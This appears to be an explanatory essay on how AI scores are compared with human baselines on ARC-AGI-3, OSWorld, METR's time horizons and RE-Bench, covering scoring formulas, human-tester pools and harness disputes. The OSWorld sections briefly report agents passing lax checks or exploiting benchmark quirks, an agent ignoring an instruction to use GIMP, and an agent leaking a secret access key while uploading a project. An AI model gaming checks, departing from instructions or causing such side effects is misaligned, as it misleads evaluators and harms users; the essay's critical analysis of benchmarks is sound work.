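An AI system's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many levels it clears and how many actions it takes. The foundation calls this measure Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. An action is a move the player submits to the game, so reasoning and tool calls that leave the game unchanged don't count.

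The calculation begins with a single level. If h is the human baseline in actions and a is the agent's count, the level score is

(h / a)²

The foundation squares the ratio of the baseline's actions to the agent's, to penalise agents that try moves blindly until something works. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An agent scores zero on any level it does not clear.

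The game score is a weighted average of the level scores, with the level number as the weight. The first level is a tutorial, and in a five-level game it counts for 1/15 of the total, while the last counts for 5/15. Here is an invented game:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
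| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | not cleared | 0% |

The game score is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 ≈ 32%

The agent cleared 80% of the levels and never took more than twice the baseline number of actions. Without the squaring it would score 43%.

Two caps then apply. The first limits the credit for beating people on a single level. The second limits the game score to the weighted share of levels cleared, so an agent that clears four of five levels gets at most 10/15, or 67%, however few actions it takes. The benchmark score is the plain average over all games and cannot exceed 100%.

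The foundation's documents give different values for the first cap. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* caps a level's score at 1.15. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* instead caps the ratio h/a at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a level score of up to 1.32. The paper's text gives the maximum as 115%, so the equation is probably wrong.

The difference can be large for a single game. Suppose an agent far outdoes the baseline on the first four of five levels but takes twice the baseline number of actions on the last. If each level's score is capped at 1.15, the agent's game score is (10 × 1.15 + 5 × 0.25) / 15, or 85%. The paper's equation gives 96.5%.

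### From the second-best player to the median finisher

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the baseline for each level was the second-lowest number of actions among the people who tested it. In April the foundation changed this to the upper median of those who completed the level. The baseline is now the third-lowest count when either four or five people finish, because with an even number of finishers the rule takes the higher of the two middle counts.

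Suppose five people finish a level in 8, 10, 14, 20 and 30 actions, and an agent takes 20. Under the old rule the baseline is 10 and the agent scores (10/20)², or 25%. Under the new rule the baseline is 14 and the agent scores (14/20)², or 49%. The change in baseline alone nearly doubles the agent's score.

ARC Prize made the change because reaching the lowest action count could depend on luck. In at least one level, an early choice that looked no worse than the others could put that count out of reach. At the same time, ARC Prize raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one mediocre level would no longer keep an otherwise excellent player below 100%.

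According to ARC Prize, the two changes together raised scores by only about half a percentage point. AI scores rose little because models at the time failed most levels, and an uncleared level scores zero under any baseline. The levels they did clear were mostly early ones, which carry little weight. The new rule also makes no difference on the hardest levels, where only two or three people finish, because the upper median is then the second-best count, which was already the baseline. It is harder to see why human scores also rose so little, since people cleared many more levels than the models did.

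The published scores of individual models changed by less than half a percentage point. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 at launch, and the April version of the paper gives it 0.50%. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. The new baseline is never stricter than the old one, so something else must also have changed to lower GPT-5.4's score.

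Taking the median of finishers leaves out everyone who failed. On a level that all ten testers complete, the baseline is the sixth-best performance, an ordinary one. On a level that only two of the ten complete, it is the second-best. The "median human" therefore gets stronger as the levels get harder, and the harder levels also carry the most weight. If failures counted as infinitely many actions, the median player would have no finite score for completing most of the public games.

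### What the average tester would score

The launch publicity reported 100% for humans and less than 1% for AI, but the human figure is the share of games that at least two people finished, while the AI figure is an efficiency score (RHAE). A direct comparison would require computing RHAE for each tester's run, as if an AI had played it.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the public game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but anyone can check the estimate against the released replays. *momom2's Shortform*, a forum critic's post, gives a rough range of 40 to 80%, read from the paper's graphs.

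momom2 calls the contrast between human and AI scores "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measure to get the result they wanted. People score 100% by definition, the critic argues, while the squaring and the weights push down any agent that is worse than the baseline. The baseline itself is also noisy, since it rests on a handful of finishers.

The point about the definition is right, but the scoring does not explain the launch results. To save money, the foundation stops an agent that takes more than five times the human baseline on a level, so any level it clears scores at least (1/5)², or 4%. An agent that cleared every level as slowly as the rules allow would score 4% overall. Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, so it cleared at most an eighth of the levels, by weight. The models of March 2026 scored far below even an average tester's 48%.

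The foundation says that stopping slow agents has a negligible effect on scores because a level played slowly earns so little. This is true of the level itself, but an agent stopped on level 3 also loses the chance to play levels 4 and 5, which are worth more and which it might have played well after learning the rules.

### The dispute over the harness

At launch, the foundation refused to use specially built harnesses for official scores because they can contain human insight into particular games, and the score then partly reflects the insight of the people who wrote the harness. In one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had built while studying three public games. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

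In July 2026, OpenAI objected that the official setup was itself a harness that hurt the model's performance. The setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model kept a record of its moves and some short notes but lost the plans behind them. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the setup also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI changed two general settings to keep the reasoning and to summarise old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

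Using OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, the same model was at 28% of the human level in one setup and 80% in the other. The higher score, 38.3%, did not show that GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of Claude Opus 5, because Opus 5 earned its 30.2% on the harder semi-private games. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on those games in the official harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* nevertheless compared the 38.3% with the 30.2%.

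Chollet replied that harnesses made for the benchmark were still unacceptable, but general settings available to every customer were fair. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this tolerable if the foundation clearly reported the settings and costs.

The foundation now reports two kinds of result. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort:

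| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score far more than the reasoning effort did. Astra scored higher at the lowest effort setting with its reasoning preserved than at the highest setting without preserved reasoning. The headline scores, 62.7% without preserved reasoning and 99.9% with it, are each the best of six and come from different effort settings, but the gap between the two harnesses is more than 35 points at every setting.

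The Standard harness suits comparisons between models because it treats them all alike, and the foundation believes that a future general intelligence should succeed in it. The Provider Adapter suits comparisons with people because it is closer to the conditions of the human study, where testers could remember why they made their last move. To match the Standard harness, testers would have had to forget everything except their notes after each turn.

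The foundation also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. Astra built maze solvers and planning programs for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

Other models soon reached similar scores. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Many smaller or cheaper models were still below 11%. The list gives one score per model and does not name the harness, so some of the gap between models could come from differences in harness. However, its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches Astra's Provider Adapter result.

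### What "surpassed human parity" covers

ARC Prize wrote that Astra had "matched and surpassed human parity" by the benchmark's measure of action efficiency. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* uses the milder phrase "effectively reaching human parity". Both claims rest on the finding that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. At the max setting in the Provider Adapter harness, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average.

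"Parity" understates how much more often Astra finished games than the average human tester did. Scores for unfinished games are capped, so missing the last level of a single game would lower the overall score by at least 0.3 points, if the semi-private games have no more levels than the public ones. Astra's score of 99.9% therefore implies that it finished all 55 games. Human testers finished 42% of their attempts at the public games, which are easier.

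The score compares Astra's action count with the median finisher's, so it does not show that Astra beats the best human player on each level. An agent can also score 100% without matching the median finisher on every level, although ARC Prize describes 100% as meaning that it does. In a five-level game, an agent that scores the maximum of 1.15 on each of the first four levels can take 23 actions on the last, where the baseline is 20, and still reach 100%.

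The people in the study also had little reason to save actions. They were told to win, and their pay depended on how many games they finished in 90 minutes. For a person, trying a move is often quicker than working out whether it will help. Models were not told the scoring rule either, but they could reason for any length of time before each move without lowering their score. If people had known that every action counted, they would probably have used fewer, and the baseline would have been harder to beat.

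The comparison also leaves out the cost of thinking. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $18,800, or $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses, though probably fewer than half of those attempts succeeded.

The games are also less certain to have been new to the model than to the testers. The foundation believes that recent models absorbed a great deal of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 material in training, partly because Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour code without having been told it. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, which makes memorised solutions less useful. A developer could still train a model on many invented games of the same general kind, while the testers had only their ordinary experience.

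ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no random events. For its next benchmarks, the foundation is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves.

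## OSWorld: passing a human score of 72.36 per cent

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 369 everyday computer tasks, such as exporting a spreadsheet or adding a receipt to an email. The tasks run on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, with popular free programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. The agent controls the mouse and keyboard of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can reset after each attempt.

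When the agent stops, a script checks the final state of the machine, not the steps the agent took. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, for instance, the script reads the browser's stored cookies and checks that none from Amazon remain. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, often because the program lacks the requested feature, and the agent passes these by declaring them infeasible.

In the original study, people scored 72.36% and the best agent scored 12.24%, or 17% of the human score. But an agent that declared every task infeasible would have scored 8.1%. Measured from 8.1% rather than zero, the best agent had covered only 6% of the distance to the human score.

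### Who scored 72.36%

The reference group consisted of computer science students with basic computer skills who had not seen the tasks or used the software before. Xie and colleagues do not report how many students took part, what they were paid or whether they had a time limit. Many tasks took 15 minutes or more, so any limit must have been long. The agents had at most 15 steps and 30 minutes.

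The published human success rates for each program correspond to whole numbers of tasks, such as 7 of 15 for the email program Thunderbird, and these add up to 267 of 369. This suggests one human result per task. If so, the baseline cannot show how much students differ, a weakness it shares with the Atari tester's scores.

Xie and colleagues also give success rates by the time people needed, which imply the following counts:

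| Human time | Tasks | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 minute | 106 | 16 | 84.91% |
| 1 to 3 minutes | 148 | 28 | 81.08% |
| Over 3 minutes | 115 | 58 | 49.57% |

More than half of the 102 failures came on the slowest tasks. These tasks may have been harder, but a student who got stuck would also have taken longer, so the table doesn't separate cause from effect.

The OSWorld paper says little about why students failed. It mentions careless errors in repetitive work, such as copying and editing many spreadsheet cells, and difficulty with tasks that require typed commands. The research group Epoch AI, which reviewed the benchmark, assumes the failures came from a mixture of ambiguous instructions, low motivation and faulty tasks. DeepMind found all three problems when it reviewed failed human attempts in its simulated house, but nobody has published a similar breakdown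 of the OSWorld students' failures.

The 72.36% is therefore the score of beginners. Someone who uses spreadsheets every day would probably do better than the students, who passed 62% of the spreadsheet tasks.

### Simular's 72.6%

In December 2025 the company Simular (2025) announced that its Agent S "outperforms humans on OSWorld", with a score of 72.6%. Simular's chief executive called this "a historic moment". The score is 0.24 percentage points above the human score, a difference of about one task.

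If the 369 tasks are a sample of the things people do on computers, a score of 72% has a standard error of about 2.3 points. If the two scores are also independent, the 95% confidence interval for their difference extends from about 6 points in the students' favour to nearly 7 in the agent's. Chance variation between runs is also much larger than the margin. Over five runs, the scores of a simpler version of the same agent had a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

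Simular does not say in its announcement whether it tested its agent on all 369 tasks. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, the benchmark's official site, lets developers leave out the eight that depend on Google Drive. If Simular left them out, the comparable human score is the students' score on the other 361, which could be anywhere from 71.7% to 74.0% depending on how many of the eight they completed.

Simular also gave its agent more chances than the students seem to have had. The system makes several attempts at each task and selects the best. According to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, the agent scored 72.6% with ten attempts per task and averaged 66.0%, or 91% of the human baseline, with one. Selecting among attempts is a legitimate way to build an agent, but a user would need ten copies of their computer to benefit from it, and discarding an attempt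 would not undo effects such as sent emails.

### Later models

By August 2026, models had passed the human score by much more, without selecting among several attempts. The table uses the results that Yutori reproduces:

| Model | Date of result | Success rate | Ratio of successes to people's | Ratio of failures to people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | March 2026 | 72.1% | 1.00 | 1.01 |
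| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | April 2026 | 73.1% | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | July 2026 | 80.7% | 1.12 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | August 2026 | 83.4% | 1.15 | 0.60 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | August 2026 | 86.0% | 1.19 | 0.51 |

Fable 5's lead of 13.6 points is more than four times its standard error, so a lucky choice of tasks does not explain it. A specialised agent from the company Intelligence Indeed, which can also run code, scored 90.2%.

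These models could take up to 100 steps, compared with 15 for the agents in the original study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100, which is 59%, 80% and 87% of the human baseline. The higher limit makes the comparison with people fairer, since the students could apparently click as often as they liked.

### New tasks, old human score

The students were tested on the original OSWorld, but Simular's agent and the later models were tested on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version that the benchmark's developers released in July 2025. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how about ten people spent two months dealing with more than 300 reported issues.

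Some of the faults had appeared since 2024, as websites changed their layout or began to block automated visitors. Others had been there from the start. In one task, the user asks for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. The blank line between them can reasonably have either spacing, but the old script could mark a correct answer wrong because of that line. In another task, the developers had classed changing the background of the code editor VS Code as impossible, then found that agents could do it by installing an extension.

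XLANG Lab reran the agents on the corrected tasks but mentions no retest of people. It used the human score of "~72% from our original study" to calculate that the best agent at the time, which scored 60.76%, had reached 84.4% of human capability. The official site still lists the human score as 72.36%. In OSWorld's case the test itself changed, whereas IQ publishers renew their norms because the population changes.

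The corrections probably make the old human score too low for the new test, though by an unknown amount. Correcting a script that wrongly rejected a student's work would turn a failure into a success, while repairing a website task that broke in 2025 only restores what the students faced in 2024. If a quarter of the students' 102 failures were wrongly rejected, their corrected score would be about 79%. If half were, it would be 86.2%, level with Claude Fable 5.

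Half is probably too high, because although judging errors accounted for 41 of 100 human failures in DeepMind's review, Xie and colleagues had already repaired some faulty tasks during the human study. Some corrections may also have made tasks harder, for example by tightening a lax check. Fable 5 would therefore probably beat the same students on the corrected tasks, though by less than 13.6 points. We can't tell from the old human score whether a model scoring in the mid-seventies would also beat them.

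Testing people again would take fairly little time compared with the 1,800 or so hours Xie and colleagues spent building the benchmark, because half of the original tasks took people less than two minutes. If the researchers kept the students' finished files, they could even run the new scripts on those, at least for tasks with unchanged instructions.

Accounts differ on how many instructions changed. XLANG Lab writes that it mostly altered the scripts and reworded tasks only when necessary, but Epoch AI reports that the update affected most of the instructions and that about 10% have changed again since. Scores from different months may therefore come from different versions of the test, which makes even comparisons between agents uncertain.

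### Faulty checks and shortcuts

Epoch AI had one researcher review every task and a second check a random sample. They found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, a rate they consider normal for AI benchmarks.

Some checks are too strict. One task asks for rental cars at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, and the script requires a pickup and return time of noon, which the instruction never mentions. Others are too lax. When a user asks the agent to zoom out a little because the spreadsheet cells are too big, the script accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10 per cent. In a third task, the answer key contains the wrong number.

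Such errors make scores near the top hard to interpret. An agent can pass a lax check without doing the job well, and it can pass a check with a wrong answer key only by giving the same wrong answer. A rise from 86% to 95% could therefore come partly from learning the benchmark's quirks.

Many other instructions are ambiguous without being clearly faulty. Epoch AI's two researchers disagreed about a request to "align" a text box. One thought it could mean either moving the box or aligning the text inside it, while the other thought it more clearly referred to the text. They noticed that people who knew more about the usual conventions for slides, images or code found instructions hopelessly unclear less often. The students, who were new to the software, may have lost points on instructions that an experienced user would have understood.

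Humans failed about 28% of OSWorld tasks, so ambiguity caused them to fail at most that share. More tasks than that could be ambiguous, because a student can guess the intended meaning of an ambiguous instruction and pass. The human score therefore does not support Epoch AI's inference that ambiguity affects at most 28% of tasks.

Agents can also avoid much of the clicking that the benchmark seems to measure. About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal (a window for typed commands), and in another 30% an agent can replace most of the clicking with commands and short programs. For example, an agent can fill the blank cells in a spreadsheet with a few lines of Python. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install spreadsheet-editing packages even though its harness gave it no dedicated tool for running code.

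If the user only wants the spreadsheet filled in, the shortcut is as good as clicking. But the shortcut matters if someone takes the score as evidence that an agent can operate any program a person can, including programs that can only be operated with a mouse. A shortcut can also violate the instructions. In the original study, an agent that was told to cut a video with GIMP used a command-line tool instead.

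### Steps, side effects and unfinished work

A success rate doesn't measure how much effort the agent needed. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) provides hand-checked, efficient human solutions to all 369 tasks. The median task needs only six actions, according to Epoch AI's summary. Even the best of 16 agents took significantly more steps than the human solutions. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of agents' speed, notes that the agents also took longer than people. Most of the delay came from the language model's planning and checking between actions.

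The human standard for steps is much more demanding than the one for success. The success baseline comes from beginners on their first attempt, while the step counts come from solutions that researchers refined to be as short as possible. An agent could succeed more often than the beginners and work about as efficiently as they did, yet still take more steps than the refined solutions.

The scripts also miss most side effects, because they check only what the user asked for. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a separate and harder benchmark from the same laboratory, adds safety checks to some tasks. In one, an agent uploaded a software project but also published a secret access key that was in one of the files, which would hardly count as success if a person did it at work.

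The 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original. One is an expense claim in which the agent must find receipts in several places, respond to an email that arrives midway and ask the user about an inconsistency. The tasks average about 27 checkpoints. An agent's results include both the share of tasks in which it passes every checkpoint and a partial score for the checkpoints it passes.

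At launch in June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit. The same model had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. Since completed tasks earn full credit, it must have averaged about 43% of the credit on the tasks it did not finish. Each attempt cost about $72, or roughly $350 per completed task.

The choice between these scores could more than double an agent's human-relative score. Suppose skilled people completed 90% of the tasks and had a partial score of 97%. The agent would then be at 23% of the human level by completed tasks and 56% by partial credit. Partial credit is useful for tracking progress, and it may reflect savings if a person can easily finish the job. But an expense claim with the right receipts and the wrong total can pass most of its checkpoints and still be rejected.

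Success also fell as the tasks grew longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that annotators estimated should take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those estimated at over 163 minutes.

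## METR's time horizons: human working time as the unit

On OSWorld 2.0, agents failed more often on tasks that take people longer. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses this pattern to measure agents in units of human working time. It times people on a set of tasks, then estimates the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of success. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, call this length the agent's 50% time horizon. They found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

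### From timed people to a horizon

The original study used 170 tasks, each scored by a program. Sixty-six were single steps that take seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take people between a minute and about 30 hours. The last seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems.

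METR hired skilled professionals to do the longer tasks in the same computing environment as the agents. It discarded the failed attempts and took the geometric mean of the remaining times. If three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, METR treats it as a two-hour task.

Each agent then attempted each task about eight times. METR fitted a logistic curve to the results, which gives the agent's chance of success p on a task that takes people time t:

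p = σ(β(log h − log t))

As in DeepMind's reward model, σ turns a number into a probability. The parameter β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the horizon.

METR's estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, with β at about 0.84. For a task that takes people twice as long, 274 minutes, the curve predicts

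σ(0.84 × (log 137 − log 274)) ≈ σ(−0.58) ≈ 36%

The curve predicts that GPT-5 has a 76% chance of completing a task that takes people 34 minutes. The predicted chance is 80% for tasks of about 26 minutes, which is GPT-5's 80% time horizon.

### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

A two-hour time horizon is measured in human working time. An agent with that horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

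The 50% success rate is an average over tasks, and an agent's chance of success on any one task may be very different. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in the first group could delegate those safely. Without that knowledge, the 80% horizon is a better guide than the 50% one, and for critical work even 80% is too low. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require about 300 varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty.

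Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. In a follow-up study, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. At that ratio, an agent with a two-hour horizon on software tasks would have a horizon of about one to three minutes on tasks that require clicking through a graphical interface.

METR does not count a set of short tasks as one long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them at once. In METR's long tasks, each step is meant to depend on earlier ones, such as in tracking down a series of connected bugs.

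### The people and their pay

The professionals had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They knew little or nothing about each task before starting it. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, and expects someone already familiar with the project to be faster. METR's own employees supplied the times for the single-step tasks.

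Witkin's *Against the METR graph* describes how participants were recruited and paid in the HCAST study, which supplied most of the longer timings. The 140 participants came mainly through METR staff's professional networks and made 563 attempts. They earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Anyone who completed a task received a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time participants had spent on it. The fastest person also received their full hourly rate times that average.

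METR timed successful human attempts at 76 of the 97 HCAST tasks and estimated times for the other 21 from similar tasks and informal trial runs. A different count in the same paper implies 16 estimates rather than 21. The timed tasks averaged between three and four successful attempts each.

So few attempts leave the length of any one task quite uncertain. In a later analysis, METR found that 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. By the same analysis, a task that three people completed in a geometric mean of two hours could truly take anywhere from 50 minutes to nearly five hours.

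Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The measured length of a short task therefore reflects this overhead as much as the task's difficulty.

### Choices that lengthen or shorten a task

METR measures a task's length using only successful attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter. Suppose ten people try a task. Four finish in two hours each, and the other six give up but would have needed six hours each. METR would call this a two-hour task, but the geometric mean for all ten would have been almost four hours. An agent's horizon is on the same scale, so the rule makes agents look less capable. ARC-AGI-3's use of the median among finishers has the same effect.

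A failed attempt still gives a lower bound on how long a task takes, since someone who gives up after three hours would have needed more than three hours to finish. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data with failed attempts included and got horizons 28 to 47% longer. METR had left out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of expertise in the subject.

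The choice of mean has a slightly smaller effect. A few people take far longer than the rest, and the geometric mean gives those slow attempts less weight. Using an arithmetic mean instead would raise the average task length by about 25%.

How long a task takes depends heavily on how familiar the person is with the work. When METR had its contractors fix problems in one of its own software projects, the staff who maintained the project did the same work 5 to 18 times faster. In one case, a maintainer needed five minutes and a contractor 81. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer about 7 to 24 minutes.

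Those ratios come from only four problems, and on one of them the contractor's solution needed changes before METR could use it. The difference is probably smaller on METR's main tasks, which METR designed to need little background knowledge. But the ratios show how large the difference can be in ordinary software work, where most people know the project.

| METR's choice | Alternative | Effect on the horizon |
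|---|---|---|
| Leave out failed human attempts | Count them as evidence of a longer task | 28–47% longer |
| Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean | about 25% longer |
| Treat task lengths as exact | Correct for noise in them | perhaps 30% shorter for the newest models in early 2026 |
| Time newcomers to a project | Time its maintainers | 5–18 times shorter, on METR's own software |

The noise correction in the third row shortens horizons because the longest recorded task times are likely to be too high by chance. The size of the correction is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

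On problems from METR's own software, agents did as well as their time horizons predicted when task length was measured by contractors' working time, but worse than predicted when it was measured by maintainers' time. The easiest problem for a maintainer, adding comments to ten files, took the maintainer less than five minutes. A contractor needed an hour and a half, and three models failed to solve it in about 30 attempts. Unfamiliar tools were often a problem for the contractors but not for the models, which struggled with the size of the project.

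### Why people have a horizon of 1.5 hours

METR can treat its human participants as an agent and fit the same curve to their successes and failures. This gives a human horizon of only about 1.5 hours, which GPT-5 passed in August 2025.

The number seems far too low for professionals who had up to eight hours for each task. Kwa and colleagues would have expected a horizon of about eight hours, and they attribute the gap to their pay scheme. Participants earned bonuses for completing tasks, so someone stuck on a hard task could earn more by guessing or by giving up and moving on to an easier one. Participants in the ARC-AGI-3 study faced a similar incentive.

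Critics of METR's fixed 50% threshold draw a different lesson. If skilled people complete fewer than half of the longer tasks, they argue, then an agent need not complete half of them to match people. They would compare the two success rates at each length and ask up to what length the agent is at least as reliable. METR's fitted curves for people and GPT-5 give these values:

| Task length | People succeed | GPT-5 succeeds |
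|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 56% | 66% |
| 4.5 hours | 36% | 36% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 16% |

By this measure, GPT-5 matched people on tasks of about 4.5 hours, roughly twice its official horizon. Progress also looks much faster, because the task length at which agents match people doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every seven months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

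The crossing point is very sensitive to small errors, though. Let a be the height of each curve at one minute, in log-odds (the quantity that σ turns into a probability), and b the amount it falls each time the task length doubles. The curves cross at a length t given by

log₂ t = (a_agent − a_people) / (b_agent − b_people)

The denominator approaches zero as the agent's curve flattens to match the human one. The same happens to the floor-adjusted ratio when people barely beat random play. For Claude Opus 4.5, the two slopes were 0.40 and 0.38, and the calculated crossing was at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If people completed 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, the crossing would be at 36 minutes.

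METR's explanation for the low human horizon is plausible but incomplete. Kwa and colleagues write that a substantial fraction of the failures came from people giving up or lacking the right expertise, but they don't say how large a fraction. Counting these cases, as DeepMind did for failed human attempts in its simulated house, would show how far the human curve rises when they are removed. Until someone does that, or pays people in a way that rewards persistence, the human success rates are a lower bound, because the professionals an agent is compared with had a reason to quit.

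### Witkin's critique and the seven-month trend

Witkin considers the whole benchmark beyond repair. He objects that the participants were a small group from METR's circle, that they lacked the background an employee would have, and that METR paid them by the hour while measuring how long they took. He concludes that the human times, and therefore the agents' horizons, are too long.

The objection about background is his strongest, and METR accepts much of it. In describing the measure, METR warns that the times probably overstate how long an expert would need.

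The effect of hourly pay is less clear. Someone on $80 an hour, working on a task that takes participants four hours on average, would earn $320 in wages and a $160 bonus by finishing in four hours, or $120 an hour. Taking eight hours would earn $800 in total, but only $100 an hour. Working slowly therefore pays better only for people who have no other task to go to. METR worries that the same scheme led people to quit, which would make the recorded times too short because only the quicker attempts would remain. Nobody has varied the pay to find out which effect is larger.

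METR has argued that the trend matters more than any single horizon. If every human time is ten times too long, every horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same. Witkin replies that the errors are probably uneven. An expert can't do a task that takes a few seconds much faster, but might finish a ten-hour task in one hour. Correcting this would shorten the long task times more than the short ones and slow the measured growth.

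METR's task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or four powers of ten. If the error grows steadily with length, from nothing on the shortest tasks to a tenfold overestimate on the longest, the true lengths span three powers of ten, and a doubling time of seven months becomes 9.3 months. If the error grows only to a twofold overestimate, the doubling time becomes 7.6 months. Uneven errors do distort the trend, as Witkin says, but only a very large one would change the broad picture of rapid growth.

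ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports the same conclusion. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested, while a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Including the uncertainty in METR's human times widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by only 14%, although Witkin had predicted that this uncertainty would be enormous. However, the reanalysis could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter and could alter the trend.

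Witkin also suspects that models had seen some answers in training, since he found that about a third of the HCAST task families he could identify have public solutions. METR later recalculated its horizons without the tasks it had made public, and most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%. The recalculation addresses only part of the objection, because the solution to a private task can still be online.

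METR had not commented on Witkin's arguments when he published them, but it addresses several of the same points in other writing. METR also concedes that most of the longest tasks have no timed, successful human attempt, so their lengths are estimated, and an error shared across those estimates could make progress in 2025 look faster or slower than it was.

Equal steps in human time may also not be equal steps in difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated the relationship between the two from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, tasks got hardly any harder for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus had horizons in or near the 2-to-30-minute range, so some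 of the growth in those years may have taken less improvement than the chart suggests.

### RE-Bench: the winner depended on the time allowed

RE-Bench instead fixes the time and measures what people and agents achieve in it. Its problems include making a training script run faster and repairing a language model with scrambled components. Each human expert had eight hours to get the best score they could. The supplied starting code scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1.

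Wijk, Lin and colleagues published the results in *RE-Bench* in 2024:

| Time for each problem | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours in total | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

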